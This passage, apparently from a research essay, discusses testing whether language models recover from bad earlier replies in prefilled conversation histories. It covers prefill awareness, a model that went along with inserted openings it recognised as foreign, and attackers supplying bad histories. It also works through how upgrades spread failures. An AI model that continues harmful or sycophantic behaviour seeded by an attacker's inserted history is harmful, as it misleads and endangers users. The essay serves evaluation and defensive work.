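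The calculation also assumes that a model that notices an insertion always passes, but Opus 4.5 went along with many inserted openings that it identified as foreign when the researchers asked afterwards.

### What a pass or a fail supports

Passing the test is evidence that the model can respond acceptably after similar histories. Sometimes this is what the developer needs to know. After an upgrade, for example, the new model has to continue conversations that the old model started, including any mistakes in them. Conversations from the old model are then the right test material. The new model may recognise that it did not write the earlier responses, but this does not matter if it would also recognise this in the product.

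If a model recovers from bad replies that a tester wrote, that is weaker evidence that it can recover from its own bad replies than that it can recover from the tester's. Its own may be subtler, and they will be in its own style and follow from its own reasoning. The test also doesn't measure how often the model makes such mistakes.

A failure shows that the model will continue from a bad history, which an attacker, a careless developer or an earlier model could supply. Prefill awareness does little to excuse the failure, because a model that noticed the inserted text and continued anyway still gave the harmful reply. The tester needs to be sure that the history called for a correction, and this is uncertain for the 10% figure on sycophancy.

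How serious a failed test is depends on where bad histories come from. Suppose a model continues the bad behavior in 90% of such histories. If it goes wrong by itself in one conversation out of 100,000, then in ten million conversations it will go wrong in 100 and persist in 90 of those. If it also inherits 50,000 conversations from an older model during an upgrade, and 1,000 of those (2%) have gone wrong, it will continue the bad behavior in 900, ten times as many as in all the conversations it starts itself.

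Testers can make both results more informative by reusing the careful tablet history and the separate scoring criteria suggested for training, to catch a model that apologises whatever it has said or one that never withdraws its advice. They could also ask the question about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence the reply.

Once the model is in use, its logs will contain some of its own failures. The developer can then repeat the recovery test on those and compare the result with the one from the older model's failures. OpenAI made the same comparison, of $r(X \mid X)$ with $r(X \mid Y)$, for ordinary traffic.
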